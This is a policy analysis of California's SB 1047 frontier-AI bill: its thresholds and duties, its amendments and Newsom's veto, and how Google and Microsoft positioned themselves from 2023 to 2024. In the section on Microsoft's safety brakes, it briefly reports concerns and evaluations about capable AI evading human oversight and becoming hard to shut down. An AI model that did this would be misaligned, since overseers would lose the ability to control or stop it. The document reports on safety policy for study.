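# Google's and Microsoft's Positions on California's SB 1047 and the Shift in AI Risk Rhetoric from 2023 to 2025

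## What SB 1047 would have required and why it was vetoed

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. Its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

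Google and Microsoft both develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), and both rent out computing power that other companies use to train theirs, a business SB 1047 would also have regulated. In May 2023, the heads of several leading AI laboratories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025, much of the public debate over AI rules was about who would lead in the technology. SB 1047 came between these two points, and companies that had spoken of catastrophic risk in general terms had to take a position on a specific bill about it.

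### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) excluded most AI. It defined a covered model as one whose training took both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations required but not the dollar minimum, which would have risen only with inflation.

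According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June, the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold. The bill therefore concerned future models.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
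- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

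Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The last item was open-ended, so developers had nothing definite to test for.

### What developers had to do

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. Most of the bill depended on this protocol, which had to explain how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

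Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

The bill's other duties would have lasted as long as the model stayed in use. It required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026, and a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to the attorney general within 72 hours if they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks could report their concerns to the state, and the developer could not stop or punish them. This protection also covered warnings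 about models too small for the rest of the bill to apply.

Much of the later argument was about two of the bill's duties, one of which was the duty to be able to shut a model down. Under the final text, this would have covered only training runs and copies under the developer's own control, which was narrower than the "kill switch" often described in news reports. A company that had released an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, would not have had to be able to switch off copies on other people's machines.

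The other was responsibility for altered copies. The original developer would also have had to take care that "derivatives" of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk. The Assembly committee strongly favored the bill, but in its analysis it questioned whether a developer could guarantee the safety of a model after someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original computing power. Based on OpenAI's guidance, the committee estimated that a model's behavior starts to change after about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) of fine-tuning. According to a leaked figure, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

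Read literally, the bill's final wording counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That leaves out the cheap alterations that should most worry the developer of an open-weight model. The omission may have been deliberate relief for developers or a drafting mistake.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, including Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether they meant to train one, and be able to shut down the resources those customers were using. It proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, to be created if the legislature funded it.

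### How enforcement worked

The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers that violated it. The maximum civil penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that neglected its protocol without causing that harm or danger might still have faced a court order, because the clause on injunctions had no such condition. The final version therefore allowed less enforcement before harm occurred than earlier versions did, but it still allowed some.

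A $10 million penalty is small compared with a $500 million disaster, but the attorney general could have sought damages, punitive damages and legal fees on top of the percentage-based penalties. Developers could not have used contracts to shift liability onto customers. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Cloud operators faced much smaller fines, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations.

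### How the bill changed between February and August

Wiener rewrote the bill several times, so a complaint that was accurate in April could be out of date by July. To understand a company's letter, readers need to know which version of the bill it addressed.

The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), set no minimum cost for the models it covered. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any model that could match their performance. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, with a margin for later modifications. If it could, it had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury and was exempt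 from most of the other duties. Otherwise, those duties applied in full. A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would have received the certificates and issued guidance.

The Senate Judiciary Committee described a slightly gentler version of the bill for its April 2 hearing in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A developer that made a good-faith mistake in its determination would remain in compliance if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model. Later that month, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced the determination with a "limited duty exemption", which required the developer to have "reasonable assurance" that the model was not hazardous. The full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024).

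By early June the $100 million floor was in the text. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the exemption still required developers to judge a model before training it, when they could hardly do so without training it. Developers without the exemption could still proceed under the bill's full duties, so the Chamber went too far in concluding that nobody could train a frontier model. But the Assembly privacy committee accepted the underlying point and on June 18 removed the exemption, giving every developer of a covered model the same basic duties. It also made outside audits compulsory from 2028 and tightened the ban on dangerous releases. The earlier text had told developers to "refrain" from releasing such models, and the committee, citing a dictionary in its analysis, concluded that this arguably banned nothing.

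The committee approved the bill 8–0, and Wiener promised to rework its enforcement and whistleblower protections. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee approved it 9–1 on July 2, and a further amended version appeared on July 3. People who wrote letters in late July were responding to that version.

The last large revision came on August 15. The Los Angeles Times, in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), reported that Wiener had removed the perjury penalty, dropped the Frontier Model Division and changed the legal standard for developers. The amendments also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. Wiener said the changes took account of requests from Anthropic, an AI company.

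The August amendments replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care", which depends on whether a developer behaved as a careful one would rather than on what it can promise about its model. California law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so supporters could argue that the amended bill mostly spelled out an existing duty. Critics replied that it still required developers to be too confident about what other people might do with a model. Russell Wald, of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, dismissed the changes as mostly "optics".

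| | February 7 | June 18 | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 10^26 operations, or similar performance | 10^26 operations and over $100 million | 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Standard | Reasonably exclude hazardous capability, or accept full duties | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Attorney general; state agency whose rules need approval from a nine-member board |
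| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Compulsory from 2028 | Annual from 2026 |
| Civil penalty | For any violation; up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost without labor | Same as February | For harm or imminent threat; up to 10%, then 30%, of computing cost |

Most of the changes to the bill favored the industry, but the changes to the audits and the conditions for a court order did not. The February version let a judge order the deletion of a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat, while the final text let the attorney general seek an injunction without showing either.

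### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the final version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it 30–9 the next day. Wiener's office reported slightly different counts, 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In both announcements, Wiener called the bill a light-touch measure that put into law what the largest AI companies had already voluntarily promised. If that is right, the companies objected less to the precautions than to being legally bound by them and to the consequences if they failed.

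Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by size. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The objection has some merit. The state agency could have lowered the threshold of operations, but a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted, as the Assembly committee had acknowledged. Still, the natural remedy for that gap is a broader law.

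Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He was right, but it is less clear that this was a flaw given the harms the bill addressed, since a general-purpose chatbot with no sensitive data might help someone build a weapon. Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on empirical study of where AI was heading, and cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body. The bill already required developers to consider that institute's guidance.

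Newsom's worry about innovation matched the companies'. Meta had told the Los Angeles Times that it feared for AI innovation, "particularly in California". Newsom's interest in how people use a model is also close to the Chamber of Commerce's view that liability belongs with the user who intends harm, though he did not draw that conclusion.

Newsom disagreed with the industry about leaving AI safety to the federal government. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) had argued in April that the issue was a federal matter and that the federal government was already dealing with it. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and rejected the idea that the state had no role in the national security side of AI. His veto message does not mention open-weight models or a developer's liability for what others do with its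 model, two of the main complaints against the bill. He also suggested that smaller models needed attention, which no company was likely to welcome. Newsom may have had reasons that he did not write down, but his stated reasons only partly match the industry's.

Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties. He convened a working group that later supplied recommendations for SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

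### Competitiveness and concession

Competitiveness framing is the argument that lawmakers should judge AI rules by their effect on who leads in AI. It can operate at three levels, and a good deal depends on which one a speaker has in mind:

- California's lead: the rule would drive companies, researchers or investment out of the state, or weaken its industry.
- America's lead: the rule would weaken the United States in AI, with no particular competitor in view.
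- A contest with a named rival: the rule would help a specific country, usually China, to catch up or win.

Newsom's veto message focuses on California. It begins by saying that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and it mentions no foreign country. Michigan Public (2024) nevertheless reported the veto in the context of a "global AI race", a phrase Newsom had not used. Readers can easily project the language of a race back onto 2024, so the companies' own words are a better source where they exist.

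A company's mention of California's lead in a letter is also weak evidence of any shift, because the bill's supporters and opponents both talked about it. The bill's first finding was that California leads the world in AI, and Wiener said the state was "leading the way" by passing it. After the veto, Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked Newsom with the words "AI springs from California", as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). An appeal to America's lead, or to China, would be much better evidence that companies were already using the arguments of 2025.

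Someone makes a concession in principle when they reject a particular rule but grant that catastrophic risk is real or that regulation is warranted. Newsom's agreement with Wiener about catastrophe is a clear case. In April, the Chamber said that safe and responsible AI development is important. This is a borderline case at best, because almost anyone could agree with it without granting that a catastrophe is possible or that a new law is needed.

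2024 was a midpoint for Google or Microsoft only if the company's own statements about the bill still granted that catastrophic risk was real while already arguing from national or international competition, and the balance between the two differed from its statements in 2023 and 2025. The label does not fit a company that was already talking about China in 2023, or that talked only about technical defects in 2024. The two companies took different positions on SB 1047, so the answer may differ between them.

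## What Google and Microsoft had said and promised before the bill

In 2023, Microsoft asked Congress to license the developers of the most capable AI models. Google opposed a new AI agency and wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields. Objecting to SB 1047 would therefore be a bigger change for Microsoft than for Google.

Both companies also made voluntary safety promises at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Wiener probably meant these when he said that his bill put the largest companies' existing promises into law.

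### Microsoft's request for licensing

On May 25, 2023, Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a policy paper with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith. The week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to license the most capable models. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing and called for a new regulator to run it. It argued that developers could not fully predict what such models would be able to do, and had sometimes discovered abilities only after letting some users try the models. It also said that society should not rely on developers' "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

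Smith presented the plan to a Senate subcommittee on September 12. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, had just proposed a framework for an AI law that included licensing by an independent oversight body. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step" and said Microsoft supported its approach to licensing.

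Between them, the policy paper and the testimony proposed these duties:

- Developers of highly capable models would need a license. The conditions might include telling the government before a large training run, assessing the model for dangerous capabilities, having inside and outside experts test it before release, and monitoring it afterward. Developers would share safety information with the regulator and use only licensed cloud infrastructure.
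- Operators of the data centers that run these models would also need a license, which would depend on their cybersecurity, physical security and safety design. At least for high-risk uses, they might have to know who their customers were. Microsoft also suggested reporting very large uses of computing power to a regulator.
- Developers of AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would have to build in "safety brakes". The companies using these systems would have to test them regularly and prove that people could stop them.
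- Companies that deploy AI would have to label AI-generated images, video and audio, at least where deception could do significant harm.

Smith said any licensing regime "must ensure" that highly capable models meet defined safety and security objectives, but said only that it "may require" particular tests. He also wanted Congress to consider how licensing would affect open-source models. SB 1047's effect on those models later became one of the main disputes over the bill.

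The safety brakes were the most developed part of the plan. Smith compared them to the brake that catches an elevator if its cable breaks. Regulators would choose which systems needed brakes, starting with highly capable AI that acts on large networks, directs physical equipment, works at least partly on its own and could do large-scale harm if it failed. Each system would have to detect unintended behavior and be able to disengage. The data center would provide a second brake in case the first failed. Smith admitted that few AI systems had this much control over infrastructure in 2023, but said this was no excuse for delay.

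Microsoft took seriously the objection that a sufficiently capable AI might work around its own brakes. It cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which had concluded that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could not yet evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. Microsoft said "yet" was the reason to regulate frontier models before they became more capable. This was a fairly strong concession, in principle, that the law should anticipate loss of human control.

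Still, Microsoft's safety brake differed from the shutdown duty in SB 1047. Whether an AI system needed the brake depended on how someone used it, so a chatbot with no connection to a power grid would not need one. The bill's duty applied regardless of use. A company could therefore support one and oppose the other without contradicting itself.

Licensing is harder to reconcile with opposition to the bill because it is stricter in one respect. A licensing regulator could refuse to let a developer release a model, while SB 1047 let developers assess their own models and release them without permission. Microsoft had also accepted a threshold based on computing power, the kind Newsom criticized in his veto message. The company called computing power an imperfect measure of a model's capabilities and unlikely to last, but was willing to start with it and move to a test of capabilities "in short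 order".

This support should not be given too much weight, because a company takes little risk by backing a law that nobody has written yet. Smith did not propose any penalties or say who should pay if someone altered a model and caused a disaster. He wanted developers and deployers each to be accountable for the parts of the technology they managed, but people could still disagree about who was responsible for an altered copy.

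Licensing might also have suited Microsoft commercially. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reported that free-market advocates and some in the industry worried that a single AI agency would strengthen established companies. Microsoft could afford to comply, and it ran the kind of data centers it wanted licensed. But its policy paper said smaller operators should be able to qualify.

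Smith also talked about competitiveness in his testimony. He told the senators that countries quick to adopt new technologies often do better than the countries that invent them, and gave the example of the printing press, a German invention that the Dutch and English embraced. He wanted the United States to remain "a world leader in responsible innovation" and supported export controls to keep frontier models from "adversaries", though he did not name China. But he used America's lead as an argument for safety rules, saying that the country was well placed to lead because of its existing safety initiatives.

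### Google's preference for existing regulators

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the company's proposals in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023) on May 19, six days before Microsoft announced its own. The accompanying white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that governments tell existing agencies to explain how their powers apply to AI and to update their enforcement. It did not propose a license or a new regulator.

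In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for advice on holding AI companies accountable. Google's response in June explicitly opposed a new agency. Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI Disagree on Government Oversight of AI* quotes Google as supporting "a hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would advise the regulators of each sector, "rather than a ‘Department of AI’". According to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*, Walker explained that AI would affect many sectors and that regulators needed to understand the "unique nuances" of each.

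This makes sense for a medical device or a lending program, since health and banking regulators already know what can go wrong. It works less well for a general-purpose model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because no sector regulator is clearly responsible for that problem. NIST would not have solved this either, because, as the Washington Examiner pointed out, it had no power to enforce rules and would have needed Congress to grant it.

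According to NTIA's March 2024 report on AI accountability, Microsoft answered the same request by recommending licenses for both infrastructure providers and foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products build on. Microsoft also wanted existing regulators to handle most uses of AI, and praised Google's white paper on this point in its own policy paper. The companies disagreed on a narrower question, whether the most capable models needed their own regulator.

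Google was not against regulation as such. Google proposed that the law require "high-risk AI systems" to have:

- documentation of their intended uses, known risks and known inappropriate uses
- risk assessments by independent experts, who could work inside or outside the company
- disclosure of the results, with protection for trade secrets
- "proportionate penalties" for deployments that broke the rules, with a reasonable chance to fix problems

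Google's position was more specific than Smith's testimony in that it mentioned penalties, but it defined a high-risk system by its intended application. A general-purpose model would not count just because someone might misuse it, whereas SB 1047 would have covered the model if its training was large and expensive enough.

Google did not rule out rules for the models themselves. Near the end of the white paper, it suggested that governments consider "thresholds (e.g., size, capability)" above which AI might pose new risks and need additional oversight. It also asked governments to clarify who, from the original creators to the end users, would be liable for misuse, including misuse of open-source systems, but did not say who should be. Google could therefore have opposed or supported a bill like SB 1047 without reversing its 2023 position, although that position more naturally suggested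 opposition.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke about regulation in broader terms. In April 2023, he told *60 Minutes* that AI could be very harmful if deployed wrongly, and that this kept him awake at night. In a *Financial Times* essay the next month, he wrote that AI was "too important not to regulate", and too important to regulate badly. Fortune (2023) contrasted Pichai's and Altman's calls for government involvement with the view of Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, who preferred an agreement among the main companies to "premature regulation". Pichai went further than Schmidt, but almost any opponent of a particular bill could agree that AI should be regulated well.

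Google's white paper emphasized competition between countries more than Smith's testimony did. Google wrote that the world faced "a global competition for leadership on artificial intelligence" and that AI might start "a new race for technological superiority" between governments. It warned that countries calling for a halt to AI development risked "falling behind those who embrace its potential". Some of this was about economic growth and some about military power. Google named no rival country, but it seemed to have China in mind when it wrote about democracies working together and about trade controls on organizations whose AI research could threaten global security.

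Google was therefore already talking about an international race a year before it had to take a position on SB 1047, so if its 2024 letters also appeal to national leadership, that alone would not show a shift. Better evidence would be that Google had begun to use the race as a reason for weaker rules. Google did this a little in the white paper when it warned about a halt, but there it also asked governments to fund research on AI safety and on keeping advanced AI in line with human values.

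### Who signed the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the statement on extinction risk on May 30, 2023, within two weeks of both policy papers. Signatories from Google included Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind; Shane Legg, its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence; Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer; and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Signatories from Microsoft included Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer.

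Pichai and Walker did not sign it, and neither did Smith or Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. At both companies, senior research and technology leaders endorsed the strongest claim about catastrophic risk, while the executives who usually spoke for the company on regulation did not. The signatures show that people near the top of both companies took the possibility of extinction seriously, but signing was a personal act and did not commit Google or Microsoft to anything.

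The companies' policy papers used milder language than the extinction statement. Google wrote of "novel risks" from advanced systems and the need to understand them better. Microsoft came closer to describing a catastrophe when it raised concerns about AI that controls power grids and compared a dangerous product to "a runaway train". The extinction statement differs greatly in tone from a 2024 letter by a lobbying department, but much of that difference already existed in May 2023, so the policy papers are a fairer baseline.

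### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House, which Smith summarized in his testimony. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders try to make new frontier models behave dangerously before release, a practice called red teaming. They also promised to share information about new risks with governments and each other, guard against cyberattacks and insider threats, and encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. They would publish information about what their models could do, where the models failed and how people should use them.

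The tests were to cover some of the dangers that SB 1047 later addressed, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The promises applied to models more capable than those already available, and in practice so did the bill's threshold. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not say which government should write those regulations.

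Microsoft also promised to follow NIST's guidance on managing AI risks, publish a yearly report on its AI practices and have experts from outside the product team test high-risk systems before deployment. Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* reported "significant progress" by the company since July. No regulator had the power to check whether either company had kept its promises.

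The Seoul commitments went further. On May 21, 2024, the day the California Senate passed SB 1047, 16 companies, again including Google and Microsoft, agreed to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models by a summit in France the following February. Each company would decide what level of severe risk was intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level. The companies would also assign responsibility for safety internally and explain publicly how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information.

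### How the promises compare with SB 1047

The table compares the final bill's main duties with both sets of promises and with what Smith asked Congress to require in his testimony. The promises in the two middle columns apply to both companies.

| SB 1047 duty | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Microsoft's requests to Congress, September 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test for severe harms before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
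| Protect the model from theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety protocol | No, only information about each model | Yes | No, but share information with a regulator |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Only in general terms | Yes, above a limit the company sets | Yes, through licensing |
| Be able to shut down the model | No | No | Only for AI that controls critical infrastructure |
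| Have an independent audit every year | No, but outside testing | No | Audits by the oversight body, but no set frequency |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | No, but share information about risks | No, but share information about risks | No, but share safety information promptly |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | No | No |
| Take care that altered copies are safe | No | No | No |
| Identify large cloud customers | No | No | Yes, at least for high-risk uses |

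Wiener's claim holds up for the first four rows, which include the bill's main requirements to test the model, secure it, write a safety plan and not release something too dangerous. Google and Microsoft had promised to do all of this in some form by the time the Assembly voted in August. The claim would have been weaker when Wiener introduced the bill in February, because the companies had not yet made the Seoul commitments.

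The claim does not fit the other six rows. Neither company had promised to hire an auditor every year, report an incident within three days or answer for what other people did with altered copies of its model. The whistleblower protections were also new. Audits and whistleblowers matter because they are how outsiders would find out that a company had ignored its own safety plan. A more accurate claim is that the bill turned the companies' main promises into law and added ways to check them.

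Even where the Seoul commitments resembled the duties in SB 1047, they left more of the judgment to the company. Google could set its own limit for intolerable risk and decide for itself whether a model was below it, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general could have disagreed and gone to court. A company that fully intended to keep its promise might still object to this, because it could act in good faith and lose. Its letter to the legislature might look much the same as one from a company that had never taken the promise very seriously, which would also object.

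The voluntary promises can show what Google and Microsoft were willing to affirm in public, but not whether either company would accept enforcement. If one of them objected in 2024 to testing its models or writing a safety plan, it would be retreating from its promises, but it could object to audits, penalties or liability for altered copies of its models without contradicting them.

Microsoft had asked for a regulator with the power to refuse a license, so it could not easily have argued in 2024 that binding rules for frontier models were wrong in principle. It could still have argued that the rules should come from Washington, since Smith was addressing Congress. When he mentioned Newsom, he praised him for using AI to improve state government.

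## What Google and Microsoft themselves told California lawmakers

Google told California lawmakers that SB 1047 would make the state a bad place to develop and release AI. Microsoft reportedly asked for substantial changes to the bill, which doesn't necessarily mean it opposed it. Both companies came up often in the debate, but there is less public evidence of their positions than one would expect, especially for Microsoft.

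Both companies sent lawmakers lengthy letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, published the week in August when the bill faced a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Neither letter seems to be publicly available in full. The Markup quoted one phrase from Google's letter and nothing from Microsoft's, and gave no date or signatory for either. Without the full letters, we can't give a point-by-point account of what each company conceded about risk and which changes it wanted.

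The article's timing shows that Google and Microsoft wrote before the bill was amended on August 15. They probably wrote after mid-June, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed neither company among the bill's supporters and opponents in its analysis for the June 18 hearing. This second inference is weaker, since Meta wrote to Wiener in June and is not on the list either. If it is right, Google and Microsoft were responding to a bill that still contained the perjury penalty, the Frontier Model Division and the "reasonable assurance" standard.

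The Markup also reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta said little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections. Google declined to comment on them. The companies may not have minded the protections, or they may have realized that arguing against letting employees report a danger would look bad.

Opponents focused instead on the bill's testing requirements and other safety rules, which they said would be too expensive for startups and other small businesses. The Markup attributed this argument to the bill's opponents in general, so it would be unfair to attribute it to Google or Microsoft in particular. If either company did make it, that company was backing away from its own promises to test its models.

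### Google's claim about California

Google wrote that the bill would make "California one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". This claim needs to be assessed separately for development and deployment, because a company can train a model almost anywhere but has to release it where its customers are.

Google could not have avoided the bill by training its models outside California, because the bill applied to developers that did business in the state. Wiener explained this to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Committee member Joe Patterson thought testing was a good idea but worried that the penalties might drive away investment. Wiener answered that a developer could build its model in "the proverbial Miami" and the bill would still apply unless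 the developer gave up all its business in California.

A developer would therefore have had the same duties for a model trained in Oregon and sold in Los Angeles as for one trained in San Jose. For a company with Californian customers, the bill might have made frontier models more expensive to develop, but no more so in California than anywhere else.

That reply does not apply to everyone. A laboratory that never meant to sell anything in California would have had a reason to keep its offices out of the state, and researchers can move more easily than companies. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks, told the committee that researchers would avoid "arbitrary limitations" by going elsewhere. He expected more Chinese doctoral students to return to China and thought that others might choose Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, where research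 money was plentiful. He said this was already happening. If so, the bill was not yet law, so something else was causing it. Also, few university researchers train models that cost more than $100 million.

Google's claim is stronger on deployment, because a company could have escaped the bill by not offering its models to Californians. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that there was "a real risk" companies would incorporate in other jurisdictions or not release their models in California. The House Science Committee Democrats published her letter. Incorporating elsewhere would not have helped, for the reason Wiener gave. But Lofgren could point to Meta, which had recently decided not to release some of its advanced models in Europe because of the rules there.

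OpenAI repeated Lofgren's warning in its letter to Wiener and quoted her description of high-tech innovation as "the economic engine that drives California's prosperity". It said she was right about the risk, but in that passage it referred to what "companies" might do and did not say that it would withhold anything itself. In a still milder phrase, Google called California unfavorable but did not threaten to leave.

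The European example shows that a large company will sometimes give up a large market, at least for one kind of product. Google would have found it harder to withhold its best model from California, where it has its headquarters and sells services to many technology companies. A smaller developer based abroad might have decided differently.

Google also compared California with the rest of the world, but Europe was stricter on at least one measure. The Assembly privacy committee pointed out that the European Union had set its threshold for the most capable models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's and already within reach of existing models. The lower threshold does not show which law was harsher on the models it covered, and Google may have been thinking more of liability for altered copies than of thresholds. Google's phrase "one of the world's least favorable" also allows for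 some places being worse than California.

Wiener also replied by comparing the bill to California's consumer privacy law, which the state passed in 2018 after Congress had not acted for years. According to The Markup, he told an audience at Y Combinator, a company that funds startups, that people in the technology industry had opposed that law too and predicted that everyone would leave the state. "We passed it. That did not happen," he said. He made the same comparison at the July hearing.

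The fact that companies stayed in California after it passed its privacy law in 2018 is a good answer to anyone who predicted an exodus, but Google did not predict one, at least in the words The Markup quoted. It also doesn't show that the privacy law did no harm to business, since companies can stay in a state and still find its laws costly. The two laws also differ, because a company can comply with a privacy law by changing how it handles data it controls, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to take care over what strangers might do with their models. The precedent is still a reason to discount such warnings, because the same industry had made one about California before and had been wrong.

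### How Google framed the competition

In the quoted phrase, Google argued that California stood to lose its lead. It did not say there that the United States would fall behind or that China would benefit, although the word "world's" makes the phrase sound like an argument about international competition.

Other opponents were already making the argument about China, so a company that wanted to use it in the summer of 2024 could easily have done so. Stoica told the Judiciary Committee that if the bill passed, everyone would be using foreign open-weight models within a year, probably Chinese ones. He said three of the six best open models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking his own laboratory had helped create, were already Chinese.

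Google's phrase was narrower than its May 2023 white paper, which discussed a global competition for leadership in AI. On this evidence, Google did not move steadily from talking about risk in 2023 to talking about rivalry in 2025. But the evidence is one phrase, which reporters presumably chose because it was blunt. Elsewhere in the same document, Google may have written about China, and it may also have conceded that catastrophic risk is real. The midpoint reading requires that concession in principle, which the phrase does not contain.

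Even the full letter would be limited evidence of what Google's executives believed, because lobbyists choose arguments they think will persuade their readers, in this case California politicians. At a symposium on AI in May, Newsom had said that he wanted the state to remain a leader in the technology and that overregulation could put it in "a perilous position". A lobbyist who privately feared engineered pandemics might therefore still have written to Sacramento about the business climate.

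If Google left catastrophic risk out of its letter, that would not show that the company had stopped worrying about it, because mentioning the risk would have helped Wiener. Admitting the risk would not prove much either, since it commits the company to nothing and makes it sound reasonable. Requests for specific amendments are better evidence of what a company wants, because the legislature might grant them and the company would then have to operate under them. Microsoft's letter could therefore be the more informative of the two.

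### Whether Microsoft opposed the bill

The most specific report about Microsoft is a Wall Street Journal article from August 7, 2024. Later accounts of the bill cite it to show that Microsoft, like Anthropic, proposed substantial amendments.

In Sacramento, an organization that wants changes to a bill can register as "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". The Assembly privacy committee's June list for SB 1047 has the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in the first category and BSA, a trade association for software companies, in the second. The Markup described Anthropic as willing to support the bill if Wiener made certain changes. Microsoft could have held either position, or it could have suggested improvements without taking a side.

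Two loosely worded press accounts seem to place Microsoft among SB 1047's opponents. The Markup mentioned Microsoft's letter in a sentence about how vocal the "tech giants" had been in opposing the bill. KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* lists Microsoft with Google, Meta and OpenAI among opponents who lobbied lawmakers, but that sentence is mainly about a different bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on AI that discriminates in areas such as employment. KQED wrote that opponents in the technology industry had lobbied over both bills, but it did not specify which companies opposed which bill.

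Microsoft belongs to BSA, but BSA's position does not establish Microsoft's own. An association needs a position that many members can accept, and any one of them may privately want something stronger or weaker.

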